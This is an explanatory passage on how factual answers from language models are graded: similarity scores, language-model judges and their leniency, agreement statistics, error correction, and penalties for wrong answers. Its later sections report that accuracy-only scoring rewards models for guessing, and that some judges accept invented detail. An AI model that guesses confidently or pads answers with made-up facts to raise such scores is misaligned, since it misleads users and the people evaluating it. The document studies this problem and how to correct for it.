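In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a seemingly high BERTScore, such as 86%, a model would get for an answer to a different question. They had five open-weight models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer 11,528 posts from Reddit's r/AskReddit forum in under 50 words each. They compared each answer with people's replies to the same post (a median of 14 per post). As a baseline, they also compared those replies with the same model's answer to another, randomly chosen post.

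The models' answers had average BERTScores of 85.3 to 86.6%, but the random answers scored 84.3%. ROUGE-L scores were 16.7 to 21.8% for the models' answers and 12.3% for the random ones. Cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole answer and the whole reference separated the two groups most clearly, with scores of about 29% for the models' answers and 5% for the random ones.

Krishnappa and colleagues distinguish two properties that people expect of a score. Validity is how well it separates real answers from random ones, and discriminative power is how well it separates one model from another. They measure both with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

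Cosine similarity had an effect size (d) of about 2 for validity but less than 0.1 between any two models. BERTScore precision had a lower d for validity, about 0.8, but appeared to separate the models much better, with a d of up to 0.63. Krishnappa and colleagues call this the validity–discrimination trade-off, since no score they tested was good at both. Most of BERTScore's apparent advantage came from answer length. Precision favours short answers, and Qwen2.5 7B, which averaged 12 words, ranked first, while Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 33, was among the last. Adjusting for word count reduced the largest difference between models from 0.63 to 0.09.

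The five models may have been equally good, in which case a score that ranks them all the same is right. Three judge models also found only small differences between them. Most questions on r/AskReddit ask for opinions, so *RECOM* measures agreement with other people's replies, not correctness. A random answer is also easy to detect because it is usually about something else. A false answer such as "The permit is valid for ten years" is on topic, so a score that separates it from an answer about favourite films may still fail to separate it from the truth. A score that barely exceeds the random-answer baseline is therefore of little use for judging an answer, but even one that exceeds it easily may still reward hallucinations.

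### What people found when they regraded the answers

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, regraded by hand the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Ten systems retrieved passages. The other two were closed-book versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. One was given no worked examples and the other was given 64. Two people judged all 1,490 distinct answers using a search engine, without knowing which system had written them. A third person settled their 202 disagreements.

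They also tried two automatic graders that compare meaning. One was BEM, a BERT model trained on answer pairs that people had labelled as equivalent or not. The other was InstructGPT itself. The table shows the accuracy under each method of both closed-book versions and of EMDR², the retrieval system with the best exact-match score.

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
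| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², with retrieval | 53.2% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 73.1% |

Exact match scored the closed-book model far below the retrieval system, but people ranked the version with examples above all the others. Token F1 also matched the human ranking poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.37 across all 12 systems, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.23 for exact match and 0.75 for the judge.

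Exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. About half gave the reference answer in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions that called for a list or had many possible answers, and 15% were either more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions or wrong references, problems that no method of comparing texts can fix.

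The automatic graders recovered most of these answers but accepted some hallucinations. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976, and added convincing detail. People marked 86 answers from InstructGPT prompted without examples as wrong, and in 47 of them Kamalloo and colleagues found claims that could not be traced to a source. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4, a stronger judge, accepted 9. These accepted hallucinations explain why BEM and InstructGPT rated the version without examples above the one with them, while people ranked them the other way around. The version without examples wrote longer answers, which left more room for invented detail.

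### A small encoder trained to grade

An encoder can also learn to grade directly. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained one with 210 million parameters, fewer than most of the models it grades. Each training example had a question, a model's answer, the reference and a label marking the answer as correct or incorrect. A large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, supplied about a million labels. People checked a sample, making 3,212 annotations, and agreed with 97.5% of Nemotron's labels.

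The encoder learns which differences change the verdict, whereas BERTScore adds up similarities by a fixed rule. The encoder also receives the question, which helps it determine how specific an answer has to be. Without the question, its accuracy on reading tests fell from 89.2% to 84.2%.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the encoder with a lexical method that extracts the text after "Final answer:" and applies a task-specific rule. They used answers from 36 open-weight models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The encoder agreed with the Nemotron labels on 97.7% of multiple-choice answers, compared with 88.8% for the lexical method. On mathematics, the figures were 93.9% and 87.3%. The reading tests are closest to short factual answers, although the models had a passage to read. For those tests, the lexical method used ROUGE-L. The table also includes two much larger judges.

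| Reading test | Used to train the encoder | Lexical method | Encoder, 210 million | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yes | 75.6% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| SQuAD v2 | Yes | 72.3% | 89.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| CoQA | No | 67.0% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| DROP | No | 77.0% | 88.2% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

The encoder clearly beats ROUGE-L on every test, but its comparison with large judges is less clear. It did better than Gemma on the two tests whose training questions it had seen and worse on the other two. The labels also favour the encoder because Nemotron labelled both its training data and the test answers, so it may have learned to repeat Nemotron's mistakes and received credit for them. People dispute 2.5% of the labels, so differences of a point or two mean little.

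Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, used as a judge without further training, agreed with only 50.2% of the labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. After training on the same examples as the encoder, it agreed with 94.3%. The encoder's practical advantage is that it needs little computing power. It takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor, so it could grade 10,000 answers in a little over half an hour.

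A stricter output format doesn't fix ROUGE-L's grading errors. Gemma 3 4B followed the required format almost perfectly on the reading tests, but the lexical method still underestimated its accuracy by 30.8 points because the model's final answers were too wordy. Using the encoder only when the program couldn't find a final answer raised grading accuracy on these tests from 73.0% to just 75.2%.

None of the 15 tests required a model to recall a fact and state it in its own words without a passage or a list of options. BEM accepted invented detail in such closed-book answers in 2023, so anyone who wants to use the newer encoder on them should first check it against human labels for answers of this kind.

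### When string matching is good enough

String matching works well when the answer is a name, date or number, the reference list includes common aliases, and the model gives little besides the answer. TriviaQA nearly meets these conditions. Given five worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy on it of 63.7% by ROUGE-L and 69.4% by the judge. Writing references as patterns that cover several spellings can help further. In a second test, Kamalloo and colleagues used 444 older questions with references of this kind. Scoring with the patterns ranked the systems in the same order as human judgment, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but still underestimated accuracy by about 10 points on average.

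An accuracy near zero can be a sign that the matching has failed. Tran excluded PopQA because several models scored 0 on it, and attributed the zeros to the matching program and the answer format.

String matching is unsuitable for explanations. A correct explanation can share few words with the reference, and a false one can differ from it by a single "not". Containment also fails, since a long explanation rarely contains the whole reference.

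Lists have to be compared item by item. *ListQA* (2026) pairs each item in a model's list with the most similar item in the reference list, then calculates precision and recall from the number of correct pairs. If a model lists four titles and three are correct, against a reference list of four, precision and recall are both 0.75. Wording still causes errors, because phrases like "title game" and "championship game" mean the same thing but share only one word. *ListQA* therefore also has a version in which a language model decides whether the two items in a pair mean the same thing.

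A plain string comparison rejects "60 months" when the reference is "five years", although the two are equal. If the reference is just "5", a containment check wrongly accepts "5 months" as well as "5 years". The program should therefore read the number and the unit separately, and convert units before comparing.

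## Using a language model to grade answers

A language model can match "60 months" to "five years" without a special rule for converting units, so SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience all use one as a judge. Judges make mistakes, though. When they accept false answers, they can badly inflate the scores of weak models, because most of those models' answers are false.

### What the judge receives and returns

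The prompt for a reference-based judge defines the labels, usually gives some graded examples, and ends with the question, the reference answer and the answer to grade. The judge compares the two answers, so in principle it can grade answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly without the reference.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used an unusually small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 784 factual questions and then graded its own answers in separate calls. The grading prompt contained a rule for choosing between "correct", "refusal" and "wrong", five worked examples, and any acceptable alternatives to the reference answer. The judge had to reply with one line giving its label. A program searched for that line and, if it was missing, for a bare label on the first line of the reply. If both searches failed, the program recorded the answer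 as wrong and flagged it for inspection.

How a study treats unreadable verdicts affects the score. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts an answer as not attempted when the judge returns no valid label, while the other study counts it as wrong. Unreadable verdicts come mostly from the smallest judges. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) allowed judges ten tokens for a verdict. They could not read 6% of the verdicts from Llama 3.2 1B but could read practically all of those from Qwen3 4B.

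AA-Omniscience's judge must return a single letter. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate judges with human graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with the human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two large open-weight models did. They don't publish the agreement figures. Choosing Gemini also means GPT-5, which wrote the questions, doesn't grade the answers.

### Three labels or four

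SimpleQA labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth label, partly correct, for an answer that is accurate and nearly complete but has the wrong level of detail. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their labels with a question about the heating value of coal coke, whose reference answer is 24.8. The table also shows the labels these answers would get under the original SimpleQA rule, which requires a number to be correct to the reference's last significant figure, and under SimpleQA Verified if its reference allowed a range of 1%.

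| Answer | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified, 1% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 25 | Partly correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

The fourth label separates rounded numbers from false ones, which helps when counting hallucinations, but it is hard to define. In AA-Omniscience's grading prompt, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", while "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28, although both answers add a digit. Another example accepts a height of 1.75 metres for a reference of 1.73, even though the prompt requires the last figure to match. SimpleQA Verified avoids such conflicts by using ranges.

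The judge also needs a rule for hedged answers. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues tell it to grade whichever candidate the reply settles on. Saying that Barack Obama's child may be named James counts as incorrect despite the "may", but listing several possible pairs of names without choosing one counts as not attempted. Kim and colleagues would group the first reply with abstentions, so SimpleQA's share of wrong answers includes some that they wouldn't call hallucinations.

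### Invented details and generic answers

Models often reply to a short question with a paragraph. Haas and colleagues ran the original SimpleQA judge ten times on each reply at a high temperature and read the replies with the most conflicting labels. Some were correct answers with extra information. Others were vague. For example, when asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that it was "a very long time".

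Their revised prompt tells the judge to grade only the part that answers the question and ignore everything else unless it contradicts the reference. This makes long replies easier to grade but lets some hallucinations through. For example, the reply "The term is *ukanusho*, which a Zanzibari grammarian coined in 1912" counts as correct if the term is right, even if the model made up the rest.

*Cortex* (2026) uses a variant of the SimpleQA rubric that marks the whole answer incorrect if it adds a false claim. But the judge still receives only the reference answer, so it has to use what it learned in training to detect that the story about the grammarian is false, which a small judge is unlikely to do.

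Checking every claim separately requires more evidence. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a long text into short factual claims and reports the share that a reliable source supports. SAFE, a method from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), uses a language model to split the text, then searches Google for evidence on each claim and judges the claim by the results. The reply about *ukanusho* would score one out of two. The generic reply that Swahili has its own grammatical vocabulary would get full marks because all its claims are true. Claim-by-claim grading therefore needs a separate check that the answer contains the requested fact.

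A rubric written for each question can cover both. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini et al., 2026) uses such rubrics to grade models' answers to questions about audio clips. Each rubric has the form "Hallucinated if ... Grounded if ...", where "grounded" means that the evidence supports what the answer presents as fact. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, checks every claim in an answer and can search the web when a question concerns facts beyond the recording. A language model drafted the rubrics, and the researchers revised them where the judge disagreed with people who had labelled 1,000 answers. For example, if a question wrongly assumes that a piano recording contains a violin, a rubric might accept only answers that correct the assumption. A person would also accept "I cannot identify a violin technique", so the rubric should accept it too.

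Soi and colleagues also regraded answers from two older audio tests that score correctness. The original scoring counted far more hallucinations than people did because it included expressions of uncertainty, corrections of false assumptions, and incomplete but true answers.

The table compares how these methods treat the two difficult replies about Swahili. Some entries are uncertain because the rubrics don't cover the case.

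| Method | *Ukanusho* plus an invented detail | Generic answer |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Correct | Not attempted |
| *Cortex* | Incorrect, if the judge notices | Not attempted or incorrect |
| AA-Omniscience | Correct or partly correct | Probably incorrect |
| Claim by claim | 1 of 2 claims supported | All claims supported |
| Question-specific rubric | Hallucinated | Grounded |

*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) defines "not attempted" as an answer that neither fully gives nor contradicts the reference answer, which includes generic answers. AA-Omniscience uses the label only for refusals, admissions of ignorance and requests for more context, so a generic answer probably counts as wrong. A model that often gives vague replies could therefore appear cautious on the first test and prone to hallucination on the second.

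### Checking the judge against people

To check the judge, researchers usually have two people independently label a random sample of answers, using the judge's rubric but without seeing its verdicts. The agreement between the two people shows how clear the rubric is and sets a practical upper limit on the agreement to expect from the judge. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts. The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%. If researchers have used some of the labelled answers to improve the rubric, they need fresh ones for the final check, or they will overestimate the agreement.

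Raw agreement can be high by chance. If a model is right 10% of the time, a judge that calls every answer wrong agrees with the truth on 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random but used each label as often as it actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that labels every answer "wrong" would get. Kazei used a much stronger grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, to regrade all 784 answers. Its labels matched the Qwen judge's on 682, so pₒ was 0.870. With pₑ at 0.409, kappa was 0.461/0.591, or 0.78. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect".

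Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge that correctly labels 95% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half the answers are correct, but 0.76 if only a tenth are. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports Gwet's AC1 because kappa is unstable when one label dominates. Kappa can also change with the number of labels. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a judge and a person had a kappa of 0.685 with four labels, and 0.74 when the same verdicts were merged into "acceptable" and "error".

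The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and the share of correct answers that it rejects are more informative than kappa or raw agreement. Comparing these two error rates shows whether the judge is lenient or strict, and researchers can use them to correct a score.

Several studies have found that language model judges are too lenient. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge's main error was accepting answers that people rejected. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on four frontier models with those of three people. Agreement was 90 to 93%, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88, and the judge ranked the models in the same order as people did. But it scored all four higher than people did, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Earlier work cited by Laddha and colleagues found that judges tend to favour long answers and that the order of the answers can affect their choice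 when they compare two. Grading one answer at a time avoids the order effect but not the preference for long answers.

### Small open models as judges

A small open-weight judge is cheap to run, keeps the answers private and won't change unless someone replaces it. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) provide the clearest evidence on how well such judges grade when most answers are wrong. They had Qwen3-14B answer 755 questions about a type of solar cell six times each, once from memory and five times with various kinds of retrieval. They computed the reference answers from a database, so they could label each answer right or wrong by fixed rules. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct. Three judges then graded the answers, given the reference answer and the permitted margin of error.

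| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy reported (true value 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, made almost no grading errors. Qwen3-14B rejected a larger share of correct answers than it accepted of wrong ones, but it still overstated accuracy because there were four times as many wrong answers as correct ones. About 42% of the answers that Qwen3-8B accepted were false. Most of the questions required numerical answers, and both Qwen judges ran in 4-bit versions, so these judges may do better on names and places or at full precision. The reference answer still helped them greatly. Without it, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers.

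Kazei's much smaller judge was also lenient. It disagreed with Gemini on 102 answers. Gemini marked as wrong 45 that the small judge had accepted and 38 that it had labelled as refusals. Using Gemini's labels instead lowers Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 30% to 25% and raises its wrong-answer share from 51% to 60%. Kazei attributes most of the disagreement to Gemini applying the rule more strictly and checking the reference answers itself. But some of the answers that the small judge labelled as refusals were plainly false statements, so the label hid hallucinations. One such answer said that the United States had no Treasury Secretary as of January 2025.

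Laddha and colleagues report more favourable results. They tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and used a program to determine the true labels. With ten-token verdicts, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was right 89.6% of the time. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.2%, but Qwen3-0.6B reached only 67.9% and Llama 3.2 1B 43.2%. A judge's accuracy could also vary widely between subjects. Qwen2.5 7B was right on 95.9% of the mathematics answers but only 58.7% of those in general reasoning.

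These accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well a judge would grade a weak model, because many of the answers came from models that did well on the tests. On one set of school mathematics problems, the two models that wrote the answers got 95% and 82% of them right. For the three best judges, 60 to 65% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. If 80% of the answers are correct and a judge is 90% accurate, with 60% of its errors being wrong answers it accepted, it rejects only 5% of correct answers but accepts 30% of wrong ones. With the same error rates, its accuracy would be well below 90% on a test where most answers are wrong.

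A judge's score depends just as much on the choice of wrong answers in the test. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on Russian questions. Gemma 3 4B had an F1 score of 0.94 at separating right answers from wrong ones, and Qwen3 4B and 8B both had 0.97. But the wrong answers came from other questions, so most were as easy to detect as the random answers in *RECOM*.

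Small changes to the instructions can also make a weaker judge less accurate. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient and give partial credit, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it accepted wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy hardly changed. An instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it could reason at length, because it rejected correct answers.

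Adding more small judges helped very little. The best panel of three, voting by majority, had an accuracy of 89.6%, almost the same as Phi-4 alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Letting judges debate made them less accurate than the best member of the group. When they disagreed at first, the judge that was right was often persuaded by the others' wrong arguments.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

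Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 right, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. This judge would be better than either Qwen judge in the solar-cell study.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The judge reports an accuracy of 14% when the true figure is 10%, and 45 of the 140 answers it accepts (32%) are false. If the model had got 500 questions right, the two kinds of error would have cancelled out and the judge would have reported 50%. With 900 right, it would have reported 86%, so the same judge overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones.

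If the judge's error rates are known, they can be used to work backwards to the true accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction as follows. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity). The accuracy p that the judge reports is the sum of the correct and wrong answers it accepts, as shares of all answers:

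p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, θ = (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09/0.90 = 0.10, which is the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is using results from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language model judges, together with a confidence interval.

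The interval is necessary because researchers estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled answers. If people label 200 of the weak model's answers, about 180 will be wrong. The judge should accept about nine of those, which puts its acceptance rate for wrong answers at 5%, give or take 3 points. In this example, a one-point error in that rate shifts the corrected accuracy by one point, while a one-point error in q₁ shifts it by only about a tenth of a point. With all sources of random error included, the corrected accuracy is 10%, give or take about 4 points. The correction can even produce a negative accuracy, such as −1% if the judge had reported 4%.

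A poor judge makes the result much less certain. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.90 in the example but about 0.20 for Qwen3-8B grading without a reference. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any error in the numerator by five. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge is better than random guessing, meaning it accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

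The formula also assumes that the error rates from the labelled sample apply to all the answers being graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments, used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation. Reusing one model's error rates for another is even riskier. When Han and colleagues withheld the reference answers, Claude Opus accepted 47% of the wrong answers from a system that queried the database but only 6 to 11% of those from systems that retrieved text, so a single correction would have been badly wrong for at least one of these systems.

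*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative, PPI++, that doesn't need separate error rates. It starts with the model's accuracy on a sample of answers labelled by people, then adjusts this figure by a fraction of the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on the sample. The better the judge tracks the human labels, the more its verdicts on the remaining answers reduce the uncertainty of the estimate. PPI++ requires new human labels for every model.

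Both methods, as given here, treat each answer as either right or wrong. With three labels, researchers also need to know how often the judge confuses wrong answers with abstentions, as Kazei's judge apparently did.

A simpler option for a weak model is to have a person check only the 140 accepted answers and remove the 45 incorrect ones. This leaves 95 correct answers, an accuracy of 9.5%. The only remaining error is the five correct answers that the judge rejected.

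## Scores that count wrong answers and refusals separately

The scores are computed from the number of answers with each label. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions, so that N = c + p + i + a is the number of questions. SimpleQA has no "partly correct" label, so p = 0 for that benchmark.

Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of score matters. Both receive the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 140 right and 700 wrong, and abstains on 160. Model B gets 110 right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 590. The last column shows a program that replies "I don't know" to every question.

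| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| Wrong-answer share | i / N | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | c / (c + i) | 17% | 27% | Undefined |
| SimpleQA's F1 | 2c / (N + c + i) | 15.2% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 81% | 34% | 0% |
| Omniscience Index | 100(c − i) / N | −56 | −19 | 0 |

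Wei and colleagues define F1 as the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions, which simplifies to the formula in the table. The last two scores come from Jackson and colleagues. Model A is better on accuracy and worse on every other score, though the two models are practically tied on F1.

### What each denominator tells a user

Dividing the number of false answers by the total number of questions gives the chance that a model will answer a new question falsely. That chance is 70% for model A and 30% for model B.

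Someone who has already received an answer needs to know the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted. About one in six of model A's answers is right, compared with about one in four of model B's.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the correct answer. It is 81% for model A and 34% for model B. Of the answers model B gives, however, 73% are false. The hallucination rate is lower than this because it counts refusals and leaves out correct answers.

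A hallucination rate means little without the accuracy beside it, because a model can also get a low rate by answering almost nothing. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list in June 2026, at 1%. It must have abstained, or given a partial answer, on nearly every question it didn't get right.

The Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so a program that always abstains scores 0. That would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. They list this as a limitation, but every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. A model with 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones also scores 0, although using it would be very different. Publishing the four counts distinguishes these cases and lets readers calculate other scores.

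Reporting accuracy and hallucination as two separate numbers doesn't stop silence from winning once someone adds them up. According to the AI researcher Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' general index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the "non-hallucination rate" a weight of 5%. If the second number is simply 100% minus the hallucination rate, model A earns 2.3 of the 15 available points, model B earns 4.4, and the silent program earns 5. (It would do badly on the rest of the index, which tests other abilities.)

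### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, answering scores q points on average and abstaining scores zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever q is above zero, even when the guess is a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

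Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring models by accuracy helps hallucinations persist. In their account, next-word training already produces some false statements, and later training could teach a model to abstain. But developers choose between training methods and model versions by their test scores. A method that replaces wrong guesses with "I don't know" also loses the occasional lucky guess, so it lowers accuracy and appears to make the model worse.

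Two OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate the problem. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, by 20.6% to 16.0%, but it also answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which usually abstained. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers also rose, to 76.7%, so only about one in eleven of its additional answers was correct.

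The same team examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include all six tests behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely cited ranking of open-weight models that was last updated in 2025. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply that contains hallucinations.

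They also tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42% but raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 under a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four.

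The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of today's hallucination it explains, because the experiment did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. The experiment does show that a method that makes a model more reliable can score worse on accuracy.

### Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

Some exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Language model tests can do the same. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability q should answer only if its expected score is above zero:

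q − (1 − q)L > 0

Now set L = t/(1 − t) for some threshold t between 0 and 1. Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives

q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t > 0, which simplifies to q > t

The break-even confidence is t, so a tester who wants models to answer only when they are at least 75% sure should deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above this confidence |
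|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (Omniscience Index) | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' argument lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. The 2026 version corrects this. It also uses an equivalent rule that some people find easier to follow, in which a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and an abstention earns t points, where t is the threshold. If "I don't know" is worth 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

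For the two invented models, the score at penalty L is (c − L·i)/N. Model A scores higher than model B only if L is below 0.075, which corresponds to a threshold of 7%. This is model A's success rate on its extra attempts, since it attempts 430 more questions than model B and gets 30 more right. Between thresholds of 7% and 27%, model B has the best score. Above 27%, which is model B's accuracy on the questions it attempts, the silent program scores higher than both models.

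F1 also has a threshold for guessing, but it depends on the model's own score: one more attempt raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being correct exceeds half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 15% therefore gains from any guess with a better than 7.5% chance, so for weak models F1 discourages guessing only slightly more than accuracy does. F1 can also be similar for models with very different error rates. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues report an F1 of 24.6% for GPT-5 Mini and 23.4% for o4-mini, although GPT-5 Mini answered 23% of the questions wrongly and o4-mini 73.5%. Wei and colleagues knew of a loophole of this kind in F1 and suggested using a fixed penalty instead, which Jackson and colleagues adopted with L = 1.

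A model can't adapt to a penalty it hasn't been told about, so Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. AA-Omniscience's prompt encourages abstention without giving a number. Epoch AI, a research group that independently runs Haas and colleagues' questions, tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty, asks for their best guess, and reports plain accuracy. Each prompt suits its score, but it would make no sense to apply the Omniscience Index to answers that Epoch AI had collected.

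A model that knows the penalty must also estimate its own chance of being right to decide whether to answer. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the figures were consistently too high. A model that estimates an 80% chance of being right but is right half the time will keep answering at a penalty of 3 and lose an average of one point per answer. Without the safeguard, all four frontier models in the safeguard experiment scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

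### How penalties reorder the SimpleQA results

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, used penalties of 1 and 2 to recalculate the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the table is evidence about scoring rules and has little bearing on current systems. The rows are in order of accuracy.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Score at penalty 1 (rank) | Score at penalty 2 (rank) |
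|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
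| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

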